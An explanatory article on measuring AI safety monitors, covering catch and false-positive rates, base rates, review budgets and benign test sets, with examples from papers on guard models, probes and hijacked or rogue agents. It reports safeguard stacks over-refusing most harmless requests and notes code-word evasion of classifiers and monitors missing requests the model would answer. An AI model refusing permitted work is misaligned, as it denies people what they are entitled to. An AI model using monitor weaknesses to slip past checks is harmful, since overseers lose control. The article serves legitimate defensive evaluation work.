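# How to test and report AI monitors so that one that flags everything cannot pass as a good one

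## What a monitor's catch rate leaves out

An AI monitor checks the work of an AI model and flags cases that look harmful or deceptive. It may examine users' prompts, the model's answers, the reasoning the model writes before answering, or the numerical activity inside the model's network. AI companies run monitors to keep people from misusing their models, for instance to prepare a cyberattack, and to detect when a model working on its own does something nobody authorised.

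The most obvious measure of a monitor is its catch rate, the share of harmful cases that it flags. A good monitor needs a high catch rate, but a worthless monitor that flags every case, harmful or not, has a catch rate of 100%. To tell them apart, evaluators also need the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and they have to interpret the two rates carefully.

### Kinds of monitor

Many monitors are classifiers, models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Developers place them before or after the main model. Anthropic's earlier safeguards paired a classifier for prompts with another for answers. Attackers got past the pair by having the model write in code words, so that an answer about dangerous chemicals looked harmless by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the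 prompt and answer together as the model writes.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, leave a transcript of their reasoning, commands and results. Developers often give this transcript to a second, general-purpose language model and ask whether anything in it looks wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in this role. Its simplest prompt tells the model to act as a safety auditor and give a true-or-false verdict. A longer prompt also asks for quoted evidence and a severity grade. OpenAI has used such a monitor on its own coding agents. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

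A probe uses the model's activations rather than the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each word or word fragment. To build a probe, researchers run many harmful and harmless prompts through the model, collect the activations from a middle layer, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over the whole prompt. A high result means the prompt resembles the harmful training examples. Since the main model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a prompted language model at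 less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### What a flag sets off

In the simplest setup, a flag blocks the answer. In other systems, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to a better one that uses more. In a two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. It could flag that much because its flags alone never caused a refusal. A later version, with probes added, ended up flagging 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues instead rely on their probe when its result is very high or very low, and use a language model only for the cases in between.

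OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal monitor whose flags page staff, who can then stop the workload. For customers, the consequences of a flag depend on the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action, whereas a task running through the company's programming interface simply stops. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, developers have no general way to resume such a conversation, and stopping it does not undo what the agent has already done.

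A mistaken flag may therefore cost a moment of computing time in one system and a long piece of legitimate work in another.

### A thousand transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts and knows that 50 are harmful and 950 are benign. A monitor reads all of them and flags 50. Comparing its flags with the correct labels gives four counts.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
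| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 940 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The **catch rate** is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags. Here it flags 40 of 50, so its catch rate is 80%. Papers also call this the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity, and some report its complement, the miss rate, which is 20% here.

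The **false positive rate** is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags, which here is 10 of 950, or about 1%. Yang and colleagues call it the false alarm rate. Its complement, about 99%, is called the true negative rate or specificity.

**Precision** is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful. Here it is 40 of 50, or 80%, which matches the catch rate only because this monitor flags as many transcripts as there are harmful ones. The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, 5% in this set.

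Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both depend on the number of mistaken flags. The false positive rate divides the 10 mistakes by the number of benign transcripts, while precision is the share of all flags that are correct. The difference matters when the mix of cases changes. The blog post *CoT monitorability* points out that the catch rate draws only on harmful cases and the true negative rate only on benign ones, so neither depends on how many there are of each. If the evaluator adds another 950 similar benign transcripts, the monitor still flags 80% of the harmful cases and 1% of the benign ones. But it now raises 20 false alarms alongside its 40 correct flags, so its precision drops to 67%. Precision can fall much further in real traffic, where harm is rarer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that misuse is rare in the world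 but not in a benchmark built to study it.

Most classifiers and probes give each case a **score**, say between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score reaches a **threshold** the developer has chosen. Suppose the monitor in the table has a threshold of 0.9. Lowering it to 0.6 might flag 5 more harmful transcripts and 85 more benign ones, for a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Each pair of rates is an **operating point**, and the plot of the pairs over all thresholds is the ROC curve. At a threshold of 0 the monitor flags everything, so any monitor with an adjustable threshold can reach a catch rate of 100%, however poor its scores are. A language model that answers only true or false has no threshold, but rewording its instructions can also shift its operating point.

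The three figures can differ widely at a single operating point. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-32B watched for calls in which an agent leaked information. It flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls, a catch rate of 82%, and 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. Only 24% of its flags were real leaks. The 5.5% is a fair measure of unnecessary work if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but a poor one if a flag halts the agent, because an episode contains many calls. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators counted as a case before they can interpret a false positive rate.

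### Four monitors on the same test

We can run three more monitors on the same test. One flags everything, one flags nothing, and one flags 30% of the transcripts at random. The last row shows the monitor from the first table.

| Monitor | Harmful flagged (of 50) | Benign flagged (of 950) | Catch rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
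| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Flags a random 30% | 15 | 285 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Discriminates | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1% | 80% |

The figures for the random monitor are averages; in a single run it might flag 12 harmful transcripts, or 18. If it flags each transcript with any probability *q*, regardless of its content, then on average it flags 50*q* of the 50 harmful transcripts and 950*q* of the 950 benign ones, so its catch rate and false positive rate are both *q*. Its precision is 50*q* divided by 1,000*q*, which is 5%, the base rate. A monitor that flags everything has *q* = 1, and one that flags nothing has *q* = 0.

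All three monitors are **degenerate**, meaning their flags carry no information about harm. This shows in the fact that each monitor's two rates are equal. A reader can detect it from precision only if they know the base rate. In a test set with 900 harmful transcripts out of 1,000, the flag-everything monitor would have a precision of 90%.

A monitor that flags everything has the best possible catch rate, and one that never flags has the best possible false positive rate, so neither rate is enough to rank monitors by. The same problem affects tests of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Papers on these defences often report how far the attackers' success rate falls, but *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes that refusing every prompt brings that rate to zero. The paper therefore adds a test on benign prompts.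 On one model, RWKV-6, its detector fired on all of the jailbroken harmful prompts and none of 100 benign ones, which is impossible for a detector that always fires or never does.

A test with no benign cases cannot show how often a monitor raises false alarms. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tested monitors on faulty chains of reasoning, notes that its subsets containing only faulty examples can be used to measure recall but not specificity.

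### Degeneracy by degrees

Some monitors in published tests flag nearly every case. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a coding agent had made a decision that its user ought to hear about. Each test had 50 cases with such a decision and 50 without. On a test drawn from real coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna had a catch rate of 90% (45 of 50) and a false positive rate of 88% (44 of 50). A monitor that flagged 89% of cases at random would do about as well.

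Many monitors could fall between flagging everything and discriminating well, with part of their catch rate coming from detection and part from the number of transcripts they flag. In the example of a thousand transcripts, suppose the monitor that discriminates, with its 40 correct flags and 10 false ones, also flags a random half of the transcripts it would have passed. It now flags 5 of the 10 harmful transcripts it had missed and 470 of the 940 benign ones it had passed. Its catch rate rises from 80% to 90% and its false positive rate from 1% to about 51%, but it is no better at telling harmful transcripts from benign ones. A reader who saw only the catch rates would think the monitor had improved.

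This gives a rough way to compare monitors that flag at different rates. In another test by Sun and colleagues, someone had altered a program so that it no longer did what its documentation described. GPT-5.6 Luna had a catch rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 52%, while GLM-5.3, using the paper's method of organising the evidence beforehand, had 76% and 12%. If GLM-5.3 also flagged a random third of the cases it passed, it would match Luna's catch rate with a false positive rate of about 41%, still below Luna's. With fifty cases of each kind, chance could affect these results, but it is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap in false positive rates.

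The same comparison helps in judging changes to a single monitor. Yang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence, instead of giving only a verdict, cut its misses from 36% to 25% but raised its false alarms from 32% to 50%. Adding enough random flags to cut misses by the same amount would have raised false alarms to about 53%, so nearly all of the improvement came from flagging more. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, misses fell from 15% to 7% while false alarms rose from 36% to 58%. Random flags would have raised false alarms to 70%, so the new prompt did improve discrimination somewhat, despite the large rise in false alarms. Qwen3-14B was the only one of the four models in this comparison to improve on both errors, with misses falling from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%.

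Training can also push a monitor towards flagging too much. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence. The model then missed very little in almost every category of misbehaviour, including ones absent from its training, but its false alarm rates ran from 64% to 93%. Someone who saw only the low miss rates might take them for generalisation.

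Over-flagging is also common among guard models, the classifiers that developers can download to screen prompts and responses. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them on prompts, reasoning and final responses. In every setting, the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content.

Combining safeguards makes the problem worse, because a benign prompt has to get past all of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often benign prompts went unanswered, using 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look risky. A guard model alone left 35% unanswered. An added instruction that primed the main model to refuse left 86% unanswered, and a prompt had an 88% chance of going unanswered under at least one of six safeguards. Some of these refusals are the main model's own, and everyday requests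 would be refused less often than prompts selected to look dangerous. Even so, a stack that blocks seven in eight harmless requests of this type would block most harmful ones even if it could not tell the two apart.

The acceptable rate of false flags depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag sends traffic to a second monitor that uses much more compute, a lightweight first monitor that flags half of benign traffic is still useful, because the second monitor doesn't have to check the other half. If a flag halts the agent, the same monitor stops half of all legitimate work.

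## Setting a false positive budget from base rate and review capacity

When people review a monitor's flags, the number of reviewers on shift limits how many false flags it can usefully raise. A **false positive budget** is the highest false positive rate that the monitor's users can accept given that limit. They should set it before they look at any catch rates, so that they don't loosen it to accept a monitor with a high catch rate. To calculate it, they need the volume of traffic, the number of cases reviewers can read, and the base rate, which people tend to ignore.

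### Base-rate neglect

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people who can use a base rate largely ignore it once they have a description to go on, even an uninformative one. They told 85 volunteers that short descriptions of people came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. A description that justified an estimate of 50% in the first group justified about 84% in the second, but the groups averaged 50% and 55%. One description gave no clue to the man's profession, and the median estimate for him was 50% in both groups. When they had no description to read, the volunteers correctly answered 30% and 70%.

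Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security, starting with a medical example. In it, 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true positives.

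Axelsson imagined a small computer network with one security officer and 100,000 logged events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both, and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, raises 100 false alarms a day. One officer might have time to check them all, but only about 2% of the alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about them. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, even with perfect detection. The detection rate affects that share much less. If it drops to 70% at that false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. Several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for this network.

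Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, redid the calculation with traffic figures from 2011, when one network received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which Erbacher considered good by the field's standards, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher also found that the best false alarm rates had improved only about tenfold since Axelsson's paper, while traffic had grown much more. Counting packets makes the problem look worse, since one connection contains many of them, and Erbacher grants that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole sessions. Even if the staffing figure is a hundred times too high, one detector would still need about 370 analysts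 per shift.

Security researchers know about the base rate fallacy but still commit it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the field's leading conferences and found the fallacy clearly present in three. In a survey of the researchers who wrote those papers, 77% of respondents agreed that it was common in security research.

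### Precision from three rates

All of these examples use the same arithmetic. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are harmful, and the monitor flags *cbN* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are benign, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the harmful share of all the flags, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

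This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged case is harmful. For a monitor that flags everything, *c* and *f* are both 1, so the formula reduces to *b*, the base rate.

The ratio of real flags to false ones is easier to work out in one's head:

real flags / false flags = (*c* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

Only the ratio *c*/*f* depends on the monitor. It is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a harmful case than a benign one, and it equals 1 for any degenerate monitor. A monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a ratio of 90. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, that monitor still raises 111 false alarms for each harmful case it catches.

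*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, has a test set in which 8.1% of cases are rogue. A guard that looks for fixed patterns caught 86% of them but also flagged 78% of the other cases, so the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate was only 1.1. Its precision was 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% it would get by flagging everything. A language model acting as judge caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5.6%, for a ratio of 17 and a precision of 60%. The judge's precision would be less than 0.2% if only 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, a far lower base rate than the 8.1% that *StepShield* presents as realistic.

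### A million exchanges a day

Suppose an AI company handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its staff can review 2,000. Its monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 benign ones, about five times as many as the staff can read. If they pick 2,000 of the flags at random, they will see about 18 harmful exchanges. The share of harmful exchanges that a reviewer reads, or the **effective catch rate**, is therefore about 18%, even though the monitor's catch rate is 90%.

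A monitor that flags everything nominally catches all 100 harmful exchanges. But reviewers who draw 2,000 of the million flags at random each day will find an average of 0.2 harmful exchanges a day, or one every five days. They would find just as many by picking exchanges at random without a monitor.

To avoid the overflow, the company has to keep total flags at or below 2,000. If 90 of them are harmful, the monitor can flag at most 1,910 of the 999,900 benign exchanges, which is a false positive rate of 0.19%. Dividing review capacity by total traffic gives almost the same answer, 0.2%, which is the company's false positive budget.

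| Monitor | Catch rate | False positive rate | Flags a day | Harmful exchanges reviewed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| Flags a random 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Discriminates, over budget | 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 18 |
| Discriminates, within budget | 50% | 0.19% | 1,950 | 50 |

The monitor in the last row misses half of all harmful exchanges, but reviewers see nearly three times as many harmful exchanges with it as with the monitor that catches 90%. That over-budget monitor might do better if it gives scores, because reviewers could start with the highest-scoring exchanges instead of picking at random. This is the same as raising its threshold until it flags only 2,000 exchanges. The company needs to know the monitor's catch rate at that higher threshold, and the 90% figure is a poor guide to it.

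The ranking of detectors in published tests can reverse in the same way. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email or a web page. The detectors read a record of the agent's tool calls after the session ends. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, caught 77% of the hijacked sessions with a false positive rate of 19%. A neural network that reads the calls in order caught 68% with a false positive rate of 4.5%. If 20 sessions in 1,000 are hijacked, the regression raises 203 alerts and the network 58. Analysts with time to review 58 alerts would find about 14 hijacked sessions using the network, but only about 4 using a random selection of the regression's alerts.

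### What reviewers will put up with

A budget based on capacity alone works only if reviewers read the last case of the day as carefully as the first. In the example, a monitor that catches 90% of real cases and uses the whole budget has a precision of 4.5%, so reviewers see 21 false alarms for each real one. Axelsson cited research in power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. There were no such experiments with security staff, and people whose whole job is to read flags may tolerate more false alarms. But if the company wants half of its flags to be real, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.009%, about a twentieth of the budget based on capacity.

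Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the system then approved some of them without review. The result depends on the assumed pattern of fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people. If real reviewers tire in a similar way, a company should set its budget below the number of actions its staff could nominally review.

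Another approach is to weight each kind of error by how bad it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for language models that check other models' work. Showing the checker a detailed record of how the work was done cut its miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised its false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold also depends on the base rate. If 1 item in 1,000 were flawed, the record would be worth including only if a miss were about 15,000 times as bad. That ratio may be reasonable for some harms, but few people would guess it from a test set split evenly between good and bad work.

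### How common harm is

The 100 harmful exchanges a day were an assumption, and a company will find little in published evaluations to help it estimate the real figure. Axelsson called the probabilities in the intrusion example subjective and hoped others would measure them. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of sessions. They report results for base rates from 1% to 10%, but the lower limit comes from the size of their test set. The 8.1% in *StepShield* is the share of rogue cases in its test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee unethical actions, pairs each unethical sequence of actions with an ethical one, so half of its cases are harmful by design.

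A company could estimate its own base rate by reviewing a random sample of traffic, but this is slow when harm is rare. In the example, a day's 2,000 reviews would usually find no harm. With 95% confidence, an empty sample of that size rules out only base rates above 0.15%, fifteen times the true one. Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 exchanges to find 20 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about 1.6. That would take all their time for 100 days, and any harm they failed to recognise would lower the estimate. Production flags give an upper limit on the harm a safeguard caught, but not on the harm it missed. For example, the safeguard that flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic caught harm in at most 0.05% of it.

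Since the base rate estimate will be rough, it makes sense to work out the budget for several base rates. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) similarly recommends that papers on privacy attacks, where an attacker tries to tell whether a person's record is in a dataset, report precision across a representative range of base rates. In one example, an attack identifies every member and wrongly names 5% of non-members. Its precision is 95% if half the people tested are members, but 17% if only 1% are.

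The next table does this for the million exchanges, with a monitor that catches 90% and a base rate ten times lower or higher than the company assumed.

| Harmful exchanges a day | Highest false positive rate that fits 2,000 reviews | Precision at that rate | False positive rate at which half of flags are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.0009% |
| 100 | 0.19% | 4.5% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 45% | 0.09% |

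The highest false positive rate that review capacity allows hardly changes between the first two rows, because false alarms take up nearly all the reviewers' time in both. With 1,000 harmful exchanges, it still falls by only about half. The false positive rate needed for half of the flags to be real changes tenfold with each row. A company therefore needs a good estimate of the base rate if it wants to guarantee its reviewers a certain precision, but it can manage with a poor one if it only wants to keep the queue within capacity.

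At still higher base rates, correct flags alone would exceed review capacity. If 1% of exchanges were harmful, the monitor would correctly flag 9,000 a day, and the company would need more reviewers or some automatic response.

### Benign traffic and all traffic

The budget so far limits the share of benign traffic that a monitor flags. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are working against their users, often sets an audit budget instead, a limit on the share of all traffic that goes to costly review. To convert one to the other, add up the harmful and benign flags as a share of all cases:

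share of all traffic flagged = *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*) = *f* + *b*(*c* − *f*)

The two shares differ by *b*(*c* − *f*), which is never more than the base rate. In the example the difference is 0.009 percentage points, so a false positive rate of 0.19% and an audit budget of 0.2% are nearly the same. They stay close as long as the base rate is small compared with the budget. If the audit budget were only 0.01% of traffic, or 100 reviews a day, the 90 correct flags would leave room for only 10 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.001%.

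The two budgets also differ in test sets, which usually contain far more harm than real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. If half of a test set is harmful, even a perfect monitor limited to flagging 0.2% of all cases can catch only 0.4% of the harmful ones. An evaluator with an audit budget should therefore use the base rate expected in real traffic to convert it to a false positive rate, then apply that rate to the benign test cases.

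Papers use the same name for different quantities, so readers may have to convert the figures themselves. Erbacher found intrusion detection papers in which "false alarm rate" meant the share of benign cases flagged, the share of flags that were wrong, the share of attacks missed, or the average of the false positive and miss rates. For the company's monitor, with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, those four definitions would give 1%, 99%, 10% and 5.5%. Erbacher advises authors to give the formula for every metric they report.

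### Comparing monitors and deciding whether to use one

An evaluator who only wants to rank monitors at a fixed false positive rate doesn't need to know the base rate of harm in real traffic, since neither the false positive rate nor the catch rate depends on it. If two monitors both flag 0.2% of benign cases, the formula shows that the one with the higher catch rate also has the higher precision, whatever the base rate.

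The best monitor in a comparison may still raise too many false alerts to be usable. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that their logistic regression would have a precision of 7.6% at a base rate of 2%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the same catch rate and false positive rate, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for each real one. A security team might be willing to review 12 false alerts to find a hijacked agent, but not 250.

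The base rate can also change which monitor ranks higher, because it helps determine the false positive rate at which to compare them. One monitor may catch more harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while another catches more at 0.001%. If the company wants half of its flags to be real, it should compare the monitors at about 0.09% if it expects 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, but at about 0.0009% if it expects 10.

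## Choosing the benign and harmful test cases

An evaluator has to run a monitor on benign cases to check it against a false positive budget. Some popular tests of guard models contain no benign cases, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score on them. The measured false positive rate depends heavily on which benign cases the evaluator picks, and the catch rate depends just as much on the choice of harmful cases.

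### Tests with only harmful prompts

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) published *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 handwritten prompts for testing chatbots. Nearly every chatbot should refuse these prompts, which include a request for help making a bomb. The set covers five areas of harm with 20 prompts each, and none of the prompts is benign. To test five safety filters, Vidgen and colleagues had them judge 3,000 chatbot responses to the prompts. About 80% of the responses were safe, so a filter that flagged every response would have been right only about 20% of the time.

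Later papers ran guard models on the prompts themselves. *AEGIS* (2024) argues that a good guard should flag close to 100% of them because every prompt is dangerous. But a guard that flags everything also reaches 100%.

Guard papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. If every prompt in the test set is harmful, no flag can be wrong, so any monitor that flags something has 100% precision. F1 then depends only on the catch rate, and a monitor that flags everything scores 100. F1 also makes a low catch rate look better, since a monitor that flags only 73 of 100 harmful prompts still scores 84.4.

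*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares seven guard models by their average F1 on five sets of prompts. Two of the sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a monitor that flags everything would score 100 on both. If half the prompts in the other three sets were harmful, it would score 67 on each and average 80 across all five. If only a third were harmful, it would average 70. Either average would beat that of a real guard in the comparison, ShieldGemma-27B, which averaged 69.6.

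The average also affected a design decision. Zaratiana and colleagues tried a rule that flags a prompt whenever their model assigns it to a category of harm, even if the model's main verdict is "safe". The rule can only add flags. It raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, where extra flags can only help. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on a set from OpenAI that includes benign prompts, and hardly changed it on the other two sets. The five-set average rose by 0.7, and they adopted the rule. On the three sets that mix benign and harmful prompts, the average fell by about 1.5.

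Rankings can change too: NemoGuard-8B comes fifth of seven when scores are averaged over all five sets, but first on the three mixed ones. Its HarmBench score of 75.2, which means it caught only about 60% of the requests, lowered its average. A harmful-only set is a good way to find that weakness, but readers would see it more easily in a separate catch rate than in an average with scores that also depend on false positives.

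*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports the catch rate on harmful-only sets separately from the false positive rate on a benign-only set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) averages F1 over seven sets, including SimpleSafetyTests, where both of its guards score 100. But it also reports a 4.3% false positive rate for the smaller guard, whereas a monitor that flags everything would have a rate of 100%.

### Three kinds of benign case

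The previous section's budget limited false flags in ordinary traffic, so an evaluator needs benign cases that resemble that traffic. Researchers often use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but one service's users may differ from another's. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to each flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chats. A company that calibrated on WildChat could therefore get two or three times as many false alarms as it planned for.

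Developers would do well to draw benign test cases from their own traffic, and they don't have to label the whole sample. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will usually contain no harmful exchanges. Reviewers only have to read the exchanges that the monitor flags, because nearly all the rest are benign.

A second kind of benign case sounds harmful but isn't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts of ten types that resemble unsafe ones. A typical prompt of this kind asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Without them, a monitor that never flags anything would get a perfect result. *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates far more safe prompts that seem harmful. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and helpful answer was possible, as when a shopkeeper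 asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks can reveal that a monitor is reacting to individual words. NotInject is a set of such prompts for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. These rates can't be used to predict the false alarm rate in production, because few users write prompts like these.

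The third kind comes from the domain where the monitor will work. A bank's customers ask about fraud, and a security team's prompts often contain malware. *CAPTURE* (2025) builds such cases for prompt injection detectors by placing harmless requests, some with trigger words, in the context of a particular application, such as one that answers questions about films or stocks. Agents are another domain where general tests can mislead. Addagada reports that PromptGuard-2, a small injection detector, catches nearly every attack in tests made up mostly of attacks but flags 96% of benign requests to agents.

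The next table gives the false positive rates of four monitors on two sets of benign cases each. Karne made the first two monitors by training existing guards on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary WildChat prompts, then resetting their thresholds so that they flagged 1% of the WildChat pool. PolyGuardPrompts, in the third row, is a test in 17 languages.

| Monitor | Lower rate | Higher rate |
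|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, retrained by Karne | 0.6% (WildChat) | 13.7% (XSTest) |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained by Karne | 0.7% (WildChat) | 37.3% (XSTest) |
| HaloGuard 1.0, smaller version | 4.3% (its English benchmarks) | 68.5% (PolyGuardPrompts, Indian languages) |
| Semalith v1.4 | 0% (requests to agents) | 44.6% (benign cases in BeaverTails, a general safety dataset) |

Before the retraining, Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.6%. An evaluator who tested only on WildChat prompts would not have noticed that the retraining had made both guards far more sensitive to alarming words. Language accounts for only part of the gap for HaloGuard, since it also flagged 22.1% of the benign English prompts in PolyGuardPrompts.

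A monitor that flags nothing in one benign test set may still over-flag on another. ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts in *Safety Reconstructed*, but the ShieldGemma models over-flagged heavily in *TRACE*.

Evaluators should therefore report a separate rate for each benign set. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 11 of 805 everyday prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%), for a combined rate of 1.8%. Adding more everyday prompts would lower the combined rate even if the guard stayed the same. Only the rate on ordinary traffic can be compared with the budget. The other two rates help explain where false alarms come from and which users they will affect.

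### Requests that the model would refuse anyway

The choice of harmful cases matters because a monitor works alongside a model that has its own safety training. Blocking a request prevents little harm if the model would have refused it anyway, so a monitor that blocks requests is most useful where the model would have complied.

Karne tested this on Gemma-4-31B-IT with 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, counting a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. With the benchmarks' own wording, the model answered only 60. A monitor that missed those 60 and caught the other 587 would have a catch rate of 91% but prevent none of the harmful answers.

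Karne also had other versions of each request written that kept its aim but changed the wording. The model answered 340 requests and refused 307 in the version it answered most often. The table gives each monitor's catch rate on the answered and refused requests, with its threshold still set to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. The first four monitors read text, and the other three use the model's activations.

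| Monitor | Caught, of 307 refused | Caught, of 340 answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

All seven monitors caught refused requests more often than answered ones, 1.1 to 6.4 times as often. Separating the two groups also changes which monitor looks best. The attention probe had the highest catch rate on refused requests, but it caught less than half as many answered ones as gpt-oss-safeguard did.

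Karne's evidence is mostly against one possible explanation of the gap, that the model gives harmless answers to the milder requests and the monitors rightly let them pass. Of 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another, two automated graders agreed that 86% had received at least one harmful answer. Averaged over the four text monitors, the gap appeared in each of eight categories of harm. It was smaller with a second model, Qwen3-32B, where the text monitors' ratios ranged from just over 1.0, for gpt-oss-safeguard, to 3.4. All the requests were single messages in English, so the size of the gap in longer conversations or other languages is uncertain.

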